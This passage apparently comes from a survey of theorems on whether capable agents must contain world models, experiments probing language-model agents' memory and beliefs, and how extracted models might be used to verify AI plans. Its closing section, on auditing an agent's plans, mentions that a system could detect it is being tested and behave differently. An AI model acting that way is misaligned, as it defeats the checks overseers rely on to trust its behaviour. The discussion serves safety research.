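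Random choices also make the agent's knowledge harder to recover. An agent that knows nothing can achieve at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin to choose between the two options, so the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. With 100 attempts, a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be up to about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never chooses at random.

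The result depends on the goals referring to states the agent can't see. Cifuentes acknowledges that if goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The agent's knowledge may also have to come from its designer, because a controller that has only ever received a constant reading can't have learned how often heating works.

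Hidden states also make it difficult to query an agent twice in the same situation. A controller that has failed twice to warm a room is in a different position from one that has just started, even if both now see a cold room. Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment restarts after each episode, which is reasonable for a simulated house but not for a real one. Restarting makes it possible to recreate a history and query the agent again, but a history of 20 yes-or-no observations, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, would recur exactly only about once in a million episodes. They find that accepting any history that leads to nearly the same belief state reduces the number of samples exponentially and adds only a small, bounded error.

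### Prediction as a bet

Nayebi asks the agent to bet on what it will observe. Each bet concerns a fixed sequence of actions and a possible outcome, such as running the heater for half an hour and then reading at least 20 °C. The agent bets for or against the outcome, and the bet doesn't affect the room. The actions then take place, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

Let p be the probability of the outcome, given everything the agent has observed, and let m be the distance between p and one half. The right side of the bet wins with probability ½ + m and the wrong side with probability ½ − m, so each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by 2m. If the agent chooses the wrong side with probability w, its success rate falls by 2mw. Dividing by the best possible rate gives its regret as a fraction:

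regret = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For example, if p is 0.75, then m is 0.25 and the regret is two thirds of w. An agent with a regret of 0.1 can therefore choose the wrong side 15% of the time. Its success rate is then 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675, which is 10% below the best possible rate of 0.75.

The same regret allows more wrong choices when the outcome is less certain.

| Probability of the outcome | Wrong choices allowed by a regret of 0.1 |
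|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 1 | 10% |

In the first row, the agent can be wrong more often than right, because choosing the wrong side of a nearly even bet adds little regret. Low regret is therefore evidence of good predictions only if many of the bets are clear-cut and the right answers vary. If "it will be warm" were almost always right, a controller could give that answer every time and have low regret without predicting anything.

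The bound also applies to average regret. If the average regret is 0.1 and half of the bets have a probability of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, the agent chooses the wrong side of those bets at most 30% of the time on average. This is a significant advantage over the original theorem, which guarantees nothing about an agent that fails completely at even one of the goals it covers.

An agent with low average regret could still always be wrong about a rare but important event, such as a boiler failure. Nayebi also applies the argument to environments without hidden states, where it bounds the average error in the recovered transition probabilities. But if the average regret is 0.02, that bound stays above 0.02 however long the goals are, whereas the original theorem's bound can shrink towards zero.

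### What memory must keep apart

Suppose a heating controller detects each evening whether a window is open, but at midnight it can detect only that the room is cold. Half an hour of heating warms the room 75% of the time if the window is shut and 25% if it is open. The controller must bet on whether heating will warm the room.

If a controller has the same memory whether the window was open or shut, it must bet the same way on both kinds of night. If it always bets that the room will warm up, its regret is zero when the window is shut and two thirds when it is open. The opposite bet reverses these figures, and a coin toss gives a regret of one third on each kind of night. If the two kinds of night are equally common, the average regret is one third for all three strategies. A controller with a lower average regret must therefore remember something that differs between the two evenings.

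Nayebi proves the general version, in which the penalty for merging two histories depends on how often they have opposite, clear-cut best bets. If only one bet in five depended on the window, a controller that forgot about the window but made no other mistakes would have an average regret of only about 0.07. A controller can therefore have low average regret even if it forgets something that rarely matters.

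Unlike Wentworth's two-round argument, this result doesn't require optimal decisions or the smallest possible memory. But it applies only to histories with opposite best bets. If the room will warm up with probability 60% after one history and 90% after another, the best bet is the same after both, so the controller can treat them alike.

Using more of these bets doesn't always help. Nayebi gives an example with four hidden states, which amounts to a room with a jammed heating valve. Whatever the controller does, the room will always be warm if the valve is jammed open and always cold if it is jammed shut. The controller doesn't yet know which way the valve is jammed. For every bet about the room's future temperature, the best side is the same whether the probability that the valve is open is 60% or 90%. An observer who saw only the controller's best bets could therefore learn which possibility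 was more likely, but not how much more likely.

Nayebi recovers the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on an outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose ten lotteries have chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An optimal agent that gives the outcome a 60% chance prefers the bet to the six worst lotteries, and one that gives it a 90% chance prefers the bet to the nine worst. Dividing these counts by ten gives the observer estimates of 0.6 and 0.9. In general, the typical (root-mean-square) error with ten lotteries is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01.

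These results apply only to distinctions that some goal tests. A controller that recorded the colour of the curtains and one that ignored it would make the same bets about temperature and have the same regret. The same applies to the two rooms that had different hidden success rates but produced identical readings. To find out whether an agent tracks something, an observer has to ask questions whose right answers depend on it.

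Nayebi also argues that some agents need a lasting record of the conditions they are in, because the same observation can call for opposite bets under different conditions. This follows directly from the memory theorem. Nayebi compares such records to emotions in function, not in how they feel, but the comparison seems loose, since a controller that remembered whether it was summer or winter would also fit the description.

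### When the environment changes

So far only the goals have varied, but the environment may also change while the goal stays the same. Suppose a lamp is on half the time, a room is warm half the time, and 90% of the time the lamp is either on in a warm room or off in a cold one. The lamp might be a heat lamp, which warms the room, or an indicator light, which comes on when the room is warm. A visitor can see the lamp through the door and has to decide whether to bring a coat, which is worthwhile if the chance that the room is cold exceeds 30%.

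| | Chance of a cold room with a heat lamp | Chance of a cold room with an indicator light |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp is on as usual | 10% | 10% |
| Lamp is off as usual | 90% | 90% |
| Someone forces the lamp on | 10% | 50% |
| Someone forces the lamp off | 90% | 50% |

Under normal conditions, the visitor can leave the coat behind whenever the lamp is on, without knowing what kind of lamp it is. But if someone has forced the lamp on, the visitor should leave the coat behind only if it is a heat lamp. The visitor couldn't tell which kind it is even after years of watching the normal room, because both kinds produce the same pattern there.

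### The causal-model theorem

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general result of this kind. They model the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside. Their theorem uses interventions that fix a variable, shift it, or alter it by some other rule that does not depend on the other variables, as well as random mixtures of these. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but must choose a policy without practice in the changed environment.

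If the agent is optimal after every such intervention, its policies are enough to recover the arrows and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the reward. If the agent has a small regret instead, the recovered model is approximate, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

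The method is to find the probability at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an observer tells the visitor that someone will force the lamp on with probability q and will otherwise make the room cold. The visitor has to decide without seeing the lamp. If forcing the lamp on leaves the room cold with probability c, the total chance of a cold room is qc + (1 − q). A visitor who knows that it is a heat lamp will stop bringing a coat when q reaches about 0.78. The total chance at that point is 0.3, so c is 0.1. A visitor who knows that it is an indicator light will bring a coat for every value of q, so the observer must replace the intervention that cools the room with one that warms it. The total chance is then qc, and the decision changes at q = 0.6, which gives c = 0.5.

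The agent does not have to observe all the variables the theorem recovers, so the model can include hidden causes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess patients well from the start, without trying out decisions at random, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms, even though the diseases may be hidden.

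The theorem covers "almost all" environments, but leaves out finely balanced ones in which a cause has no effect on the expected reward. For example, a faulty valve might make the room's temperature vary more without changing its average, when only the average matters. The theorem also requires the best policy to depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise an agent could use one policy everywhere. The agent's decision must also not affect the variables that determine its reward. A visitor choosing a coat meets this condition because the coat doesn't change the room's temperature, but a thermostat doesn't meet it because it controls the heating.

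### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. To plan for any goal in the room with the lamp, an agent needs to know only how likely each combination of lamp and temperature is to follow another, given the agent's actions. These probabilities can be the same whether the lamp warms the room or indicates that the room is warm. The agent therefore needs to know which is true only if someone may interfere with the lamp or the temperature.

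Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. To achieve some of its goals, the agent would need to know whether switching on the lamp warmed the room, if it could switch the lamp on. The additional knowledge concerns changes that the agent doesn't make.

Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any reward that depends on the variables in the model. On this basis, Richens and Everitt argue that an agent that can adapt to every intervention while pursuing one goal already has the knowledge it would need for other goals. It might still fail at them because it is bad at planning.

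The comparison depends on both demands being very broad, since one theorem assumes competence at every goal up to some depth and the other assumes competence after every permitted intervention. An agent that only had to cope with a slightly colder room might need far less knowledge than one with a thousand goals. The theorems also differ in that one covers long sequences of actions that change the environment, while the other covers a single decision that doesn't. Still, the lamp example shows that handling some changes takes knowledge that no goal in the fixed environment requires.

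Even exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi demonstrates this with two environments that each depend on a hidden coin toss. In a heating version of the example, the coin alone determines whether the first room becomes warm. In the second room, heads makes the room warm if the heater is off and cold if it is on, while tails does the opposite. Both rooms have a 50% chance of becoming warm, whether the heater is on or off. But if the heater was off and the room became warm, switching it on would have made no difference in the first room and would have left the second room cold.

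### Objections and extensions

A forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls the theorem a real advance but objects that the agent learns directly which intervention has occurred. Real agents have to detect changes with sensors that are part of the environment. Richens and Everitt had argued that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires, the harder one requires too. That is correct, but the harder task may be impossible, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can't achieve low regret. If the lamp is an indicator light, it looks the same to the visitor whether the room is warm or someone has forced the lamp on. The visitor should leave the coat behind in the first case and bring it in the second, and no policy based only on the lamp can do both.

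The post also calls the term "world model" misleading, because the theorem recovers a model from the agent's behaviour without showing that the agent uses it internally. The same limitation applies to the theorem about goals. This criticism of the title is fair, though the recovered model can still help predict how the agent would behave after a change.

The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from its training data. Without some further assumption, an agent can't tell from data collected only in the normal room whether the lamp is a heat lamp, so no training method could guarantee good decisions after every intervention. Data from a changed room may help, even if they include only the lamp. If someone warms the room with a portable stove and the lamp is on more often than before, the lamp must be an indicator light.

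The original proof leaves out most robots and controllers, since their actions affect the variables that determine their reward. The forum post calls this restriction "pretty major", while Richens and Everitt thought that it mainly simplified their proofs and expected the result to hold without it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) supports that expectation with a proof that agents must learn a causal model to adapt even if their actions affect the environment, as with an industrial robot that moves around a plant and transforms products. The paper also demonstrates an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge, in settings with one agent and with several. The algorithm requires the optimal policy for each changed environment, which would be hard to obtain for a robot in a real plant.

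## What language-model agents observe, remember and model

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a program called a *harness* treats some of the model's output as actions, carries them out and returns the results as more text. Developers use these agents to write software, search the web and operate other programs. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of such environments, so researchers must find out by experiment what the agents sense, remember and model.

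### From instruction to action

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an office is cold on Monday mornings and to correct the heating schedule. The harness sends the model the instruction, a description of the available tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model typically writes some reasoning and then a request, such as one to open the temperature log. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model's weights stay fixed during this process, so the agent can learn about this office only from what the harness sends the model.

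A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can receive at once. If a harness allows 175,000 characters and the log has one 22-character line per minute, about five and a half days of readings will fill the window. The agent therefore has to choose which part of the log to open. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a realistic environment's state may be too large for a single prompt, which can then omit relevant evidence and include a lot of irrelevant material.

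When the record gets too long, the harness can delete the oldest part, replace it with a summary, or save it to a file that the agent can reopen. Deletion may remove the only reading that explained a problem. A summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it. A file can keep everything, but the agent still has to reopen it at the right time.

An agent can also have the right information and fail to act on it. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. On 63% of its steps, the model carried out no action because its command was malformed or impossible at that point, even though the prompt listed the permitted actions.

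### How much agents measure before they act

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested models on building the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each model chose the two from a set of three to five, all between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

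One measurement per block is often too few. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres high, single measurements put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block reduces this to about 10%.

A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at measuring, or it may be able to measure well but not do so. To tell these apart, Everitt and his co-authors also had each model estimate one block's height, with no tower to build. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would have built with estimates of that quality. A model's *goal-directedness* is its actual improvement over random choice as a share of the improvement in the simulation. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres and the simulated towers average 17.5, a model whose actual towers average 16.5 scores 0.6.

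All eight models took fewer measurements when they had to build a tower than when measuring was the whole task. The length of the text did not explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. A prompt urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to try hard improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

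Stopping early can be sensible if gathering information has a downside, as it does for the satisficing learners described earlier. This task did not penalize measurements, but Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short. So the experiment shows that the models passed up useful information, but not why. It also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies, and the eight models it tested are now far behind the best.

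*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests newer models on a similar question. An agent explores a set of rooms by moving, turning and looking, then answers questions about where things are. The same model also answers after receiving a record of somebody else's exploration. With images as observations, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% when it received the record and 46.0% when it explored for itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less, from 60.5% to 57.3%. The models took at least 14 steps to explore, compared with about nine for a simple scripted explorer, without producing more accurate maps.

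In the text version, Zhang and colleagues measure exploration in bits. If an object could at first be in any of 64 places, its position has an entropy of 6 bits. Observations that narrow this to four places reduce the entropy to 2 bits, removing two thirds of the agent's uncertainty. They can then distinguish an agent that looked in the wrong places from one that saw enough but reasoned badly.

### What an agent carries from one step to the next

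The clearest evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that it finished 60% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model keep any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. The model can be set to different levels of reasoning effort.

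| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

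Both columns of the table use the same weights and games, so the difference in scores must come from how the harness handles the agent's past. Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with a good memory and no reasoning effort than with only its notes and maximum effort. On 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the runs with good memory, which used the Provider Adapter, took 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

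It is harder to say what the agent needed to remember. The two harnesses differ in both retained reasoning and compaction, and the published scores do not separate their effects. No one outside OpenAI can inspect the private reasoning to see which parts mattered or measure them in bits. Astra's notes could in principle have held everything it needed to play well, so part of the loss may come from poor choices about what to write down.

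Unfamiliarity may also have contributed, since OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained. A person used to working from memory might likewise do badly in their first week of working only from notes, even complete ones. Oddly, Astra did worse in the table's Standard harness results with low effort than with none, possibly because a model with reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in visible text, which the harness keeps.

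Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that those scores came from different harnesses, and that Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. Memory does not fully explain Astra's higher score either, since Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same help, although Sol played the public games and Astra played the semi-private ones.

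### Othello boards, taxi routes and orbits

Language models are trained to predict text, and researchers have long disputed whether this leads them to model whatever produced the text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves. They found a representation of the board inside the model that affected its predictions.

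*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested two Othello models more severely, by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The model trained on computer-generated games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. A model trained on random taxi routes showed a similar weakness. Two routes that end at the same junction have the same possible continuations, so the model should treat them alike. It did so 100% of the time when the test compared only the next turn, but 50% of the time when it compared longer continuations.

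In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it then predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Next, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, they supplied two true forces from every test system. Within a system, only the planet's distance from its sun varied.

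A search for the formula that best matched the network's answers produced a different, physically meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

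They also gave three general-purpose models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, and none of the three models is recent.

The Othello results in the same paper suggest that a network may learn just enough of the state to predict the next move, rather than the full state. When a network trained on Othello moves had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one.

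This is roughly what we should expect from the theorems about memory. In Wentworth's two-round argument, an agent has to store a full belief state because it loses access to the original evidence. A network that reads the whole list of moves before every prediction still has that evidence, so it can compute what the next prediction needs and leave the rest of the board uncomputed until a later prediction depends on it.

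### Predicting the effects of actions

An agent has to predict the results of its actions, which text prediction alone may not teach it to do. Several groups have therefore trained language models to predict the next observation from the current one and a chosen action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that this training raised the accuracy of a model's explicit predictions in computer-terminal tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, and attributes the model's better performance as an agent to this improvement.

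If errors were independent, a model that was right 78.3% of the time would make ten correct predictions in a row only about 9% of the time. An agent can succeed with far fewer correct predictions in a row because it sees the real result of each action before choosing the next. Brooks's robots also relied on this feedback.

Che and colleagues doubted that better prediction caused such gains. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They rewarded the first for predicting the true next observation in ALFWorld, the second for predicting a mismatched observation from another moment in the game, and the third by coin toss. A separate language model judged the accuracy of their predictions.

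| Training | Predictions judged correct | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training the model on false predictions made its own predictions much worse but still tripled the share of tasks it completed in one attempt. Training on true observations instead made that share less than three percentage points higher. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two trained models.

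Much of the improvement seems to have come from getting stuck in loops less often. The untrained model spent about 25% of its steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions, compared with 2% to 3% for the three trained models. An agent can break out of a loop without a better model of its environment, just as a robot vacuum cleaner can by turning in a random direction.

This is strong evidence that improved success doesn't imply good prediction, at least for a small model that fails most of its tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model acted without any knowledge of its environment. In one example, the model trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, tried it anyway "just in case", and succeeded. Its stated prediction was wrong, but it still chose an action a person who understood microwaves would choose.

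*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that an agent often needs only the information that affects its next action, so its next observation may also be the wrong thing to predict. In two environments, training on targets chosen on this basis worked better than training on full observations. Polani's concept of relevant information rests on the same idea. For example, an agent that wants to leave a room needs to predict whether the door will open, but not what is written on its label.

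A more direct test is to let an agent explore an environment and then test what it learned. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), agents explore 43 small grid worlds without reward. They must then fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the rules have changed, or reach a specified arrangement. The agents know the type of task in advance but not the details, so they can't prepare by learning a single sequence of actions. The 517 human participants did substantially better than five leading AI models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs.

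In later ARC-AGI-3 results, however, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter harness. An agent that tried every possibility would have needed far more actions, so Astra must have predicted many effects of its actions before taking them.

Astra's notes also contain recognisable models. One entry is a state estimate that records the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and the fact that the player is carrying nothing. Others describe rules and multi-step plans in a compact notation that Astra devised while playing. In a third harness, which allowed it to run programs, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze with guards and added code for combat and the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against its observations. Code that calculates the next state from the current state and an action is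 a world model in the strict sense, and people can read it directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

### Maps inside the network

Researchers have also looked for an agent's beliefs in the network itself. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal, and asked it for one move at a time. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to infer from the model's internal activity what each square contained.

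The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Even on 15-by-15 grids, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was much less reliable about walls. On grids where this probe got 76% of the squares right, a simpler one got only 39%. The model may store the map in a complicated form, but the more powerful probe may also be computing part of the map itself.

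If the recovered map represents what the model believes, some moves that are wrong on the real grid should be right on the map. This was true of 58% of the wrong moves. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random choice among the four possible moves would be right at least 25% of the time. Overall, the real grid accounted for slightly more of the model's moves (87%) than the map did (82.5%).

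The probe recovers an imprecise map of the grid, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model acts on a range of possible positions. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the map accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates makes any move more likely to count as correct, so this is modest support for a belief state.

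As the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. An agent that has chosen its move can discard the map it used, particularly if the harness is about to show it the grid again.

Finding information in a network does not prove that the network uses it. Changing the activity in any single layer, at the places in the text where the probe had read the map, did not affect the model's moves. Only changes to all the layers at once, at other places in the text, affected them. The agent could also see the whole grid, so it had no hidden state to form beliefs about. Arghal and colleagues chose this setting partly because even leading models did badly when part of the grid was hidden.

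Zhang and colleagues tested agents' beliefs about hidden things by asking them to write out their map of the rooms at every step. The maps were unstable and often lost information that had been correct at an earlier step. When the experimenters moved objects, agents often kept reporting the old positions after seeing the new ones, especially when they worked from images. A proper belief state would have changed at once. But what an agent writes may differ from what guides its actions, as the microwave example shows.

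### Which conditions these agents meet

Whether a language model has a coherent world model seems to depend on what its training and task require. The Othello model that survived interference had learned from computer-generated games, which probably covered a wider range of boards than championship games do. The orbit predictor did not have to predict a force until Vafa and colleagues gave it that task. Astra's games required it to work out rules and plan with them, and its notes and programs contain both rules and plans. An agent could still use local rules, for example by combining an accurate model of a maze with crude habits for deciding when to explore.

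The theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents with many goals would show that an agent has a model of its environment, if the agent met the theorem's conditions. Language-model agents usually break most of them. They seldom see the environment's full state, normally choose their words partly at random, and can take steps that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Cifuentes's version allows for hidden states and random choices, but it still requires a failure rate below one half on every goal up to a given depth, which none of these experiments comes close to establishing.

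Nayebi's theorems require only low average regret, a more realistic condition. But an observer who applies them has to know how well the best possible agent would do, which can be calculated for a grid world but not for repairing a company's accounting software.

Of all these tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the conditions of the original theorem. Its rules are deterministic, so every transition probability is either 0 or 1. For such probabilities the theorem's error bound is zero, even for short goals and agents with high failure rates. But the theorem applies only to agents that accept many goals, and each level sets just one, so an agent can win without modelling the parts of the game it doesn't need. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

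### Hours of work and goal depth

Results on long tasks may not show that agents now pursue deep goals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The estimates also depend on statistical choices, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

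A time horizon can't be converted into a goal depth, which is the number of sub-goals in a goal. A programmer may spend eight hours on a goal with perhaps two sub-goals, finding one wrong character in a large program and replacing it. Trying 25 times to heat a cold room and counting the successes is a goal with a depth of 51, but a person could finish it in a morning if the room's temperature changes quickly.

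The two measures also treat failure differently. A 50% time horizon is an average over tasks, so an agent could reach it by succeeding half the time on every task of a given length, or by always succeeding on half of those tasks and always failing on the rest. If a perfect agent would complete all of them, the first agent has a failure rate of 0.5 on each. The theorem for agents with many goals could still apply to it if the tasks covered the right goals. The second agent has a failure rate of 1 on half of the tasks, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what it knows.

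## Consequences for building and checking AI agents

No language-model agent has clearly met the conditions of the theorems about agents with many goals. Researchers still use those theorems to draw conclusions about how to train AI agents and check their plans, and about how capable the agents can become. Most of these conclusions need a premise that the theorems do not provide.

### Whether training can avoid a world model

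Richens and colleagues conclude from their extraction theorem that no training method can produce a general agent without giving it a world model. The conclusion depends on the agent being general, meaning that it does reasonably well at the goals that test each transition. For the world model to be precise, the agent must keep doing so as those goals get longer.

One common type of agent chooses each action from the present state and the goal alone, without memory or randomness. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. This can happen because small shortfalls compound with each added sub-goal.

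This does not refute the original theorem, which covers goals up to a fixed depth. It does mean that an imperfect agent of this type can't be "general" at every depth, so the theorem never forces its model to become exact. (Agents with memory, including most language-model agents, fall outside Lu and colleagues' proof.)

We can still draw the weaker conclusion that an agent must have the parts of a model on which its successes depend. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent that can carry out a set of basic instructions across many related tasks must contain a *partial* world model. Such a model predicts the results of only some actions, or only some features of those results. For example, a robot arm that reliably picks up any uncovered red block, whether it is building a tower or clearing a table, must encode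 something about what happens when it closes its gripper, but it may encode nothing about what happens when it drops a block on the floor.

Even then, the agent needn't have *learned* the model. Programmers usually give a chess program the rules of chess, and under the theorems, those rules would be part of what the program's policy encodes.

### Checking plans against a model

If a capable agent encodes a world model, people might be able to extract the model and use it to check what the agent intends to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a check could work. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Without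 a world model, a verifier could prove that a heating controller never runs the boiler above half power, but it couldn't prove that the bedrooms never get dangerously hot.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
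| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Engineers can write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but probably not for an economy or an ecosystem. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from the agent in domains that it understands better than its supervisors do. Because the procedure needs only the agent's choices, an auditor could use it on a system whose weights are private.

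The number of questions is a serious obstacle to extraction. Nayebi notes that extraction uses roughly n|A||S|² goals, where n is the number of attempts per goal, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. A house described by thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each window is open, has about a billion states. With five actions and only five questions per transition, extraction would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ questions, or about 900,000 years at a million questions per second.

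The auditor needs far fewer questions if each fact depends only on the action and on three facts from the previous step. The house then has 1,200 probabilities to recover, and about 6,000 questions would be enough. But the auditor would already have to know which facts affect which others, and providing that knowledge is a large part of a model's purpose.

Rare events are harder still, because telling a transition with a probability of one in a million from an impossible one would require goals with about 700,000 attempts each. Safety specifications are often about such events. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover *all* future effects relevant to the specification, preferably by overestimating what could go wrong, but an extracted model may leave out whatever the agent did not need to consider.

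Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time by asking it to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes. If heating a cold room works 30% of the time, the most likely result of ten attempts is three successes, so an optimal controller prefers three to either two or four. These choices imply that the probability is between 3/11 and 4/11, and the procedure takes the midpoint, about 0.32. For a failure rate of 0.1, a probability of 0.5 and fifty attempts, the error is at most about 0.04, compared with 0.07 under the original theorem.

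However, the certificate takes the true probability as an input and checks that the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands a step people have already measured, such as logging in to a website, but it can't supply a trustworthy model of a domain that nobody else understands. Lu and colleagues also prove that, for transitions that aren't certified, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ non-trivially from the real dynamics.

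A check based on the agent's own model can also miss harm that the agent doesn't foresee. If the agent wrongly believes that a blocked flue is harmless, the extracted model may contain the same mistake, and the check would then pass a plan that blocks the flue. Such a check works best against harm that the agent foresees and disregards. Even then, it assumes that the agent answers the auditor's questions as competently as it would pursue real goals, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

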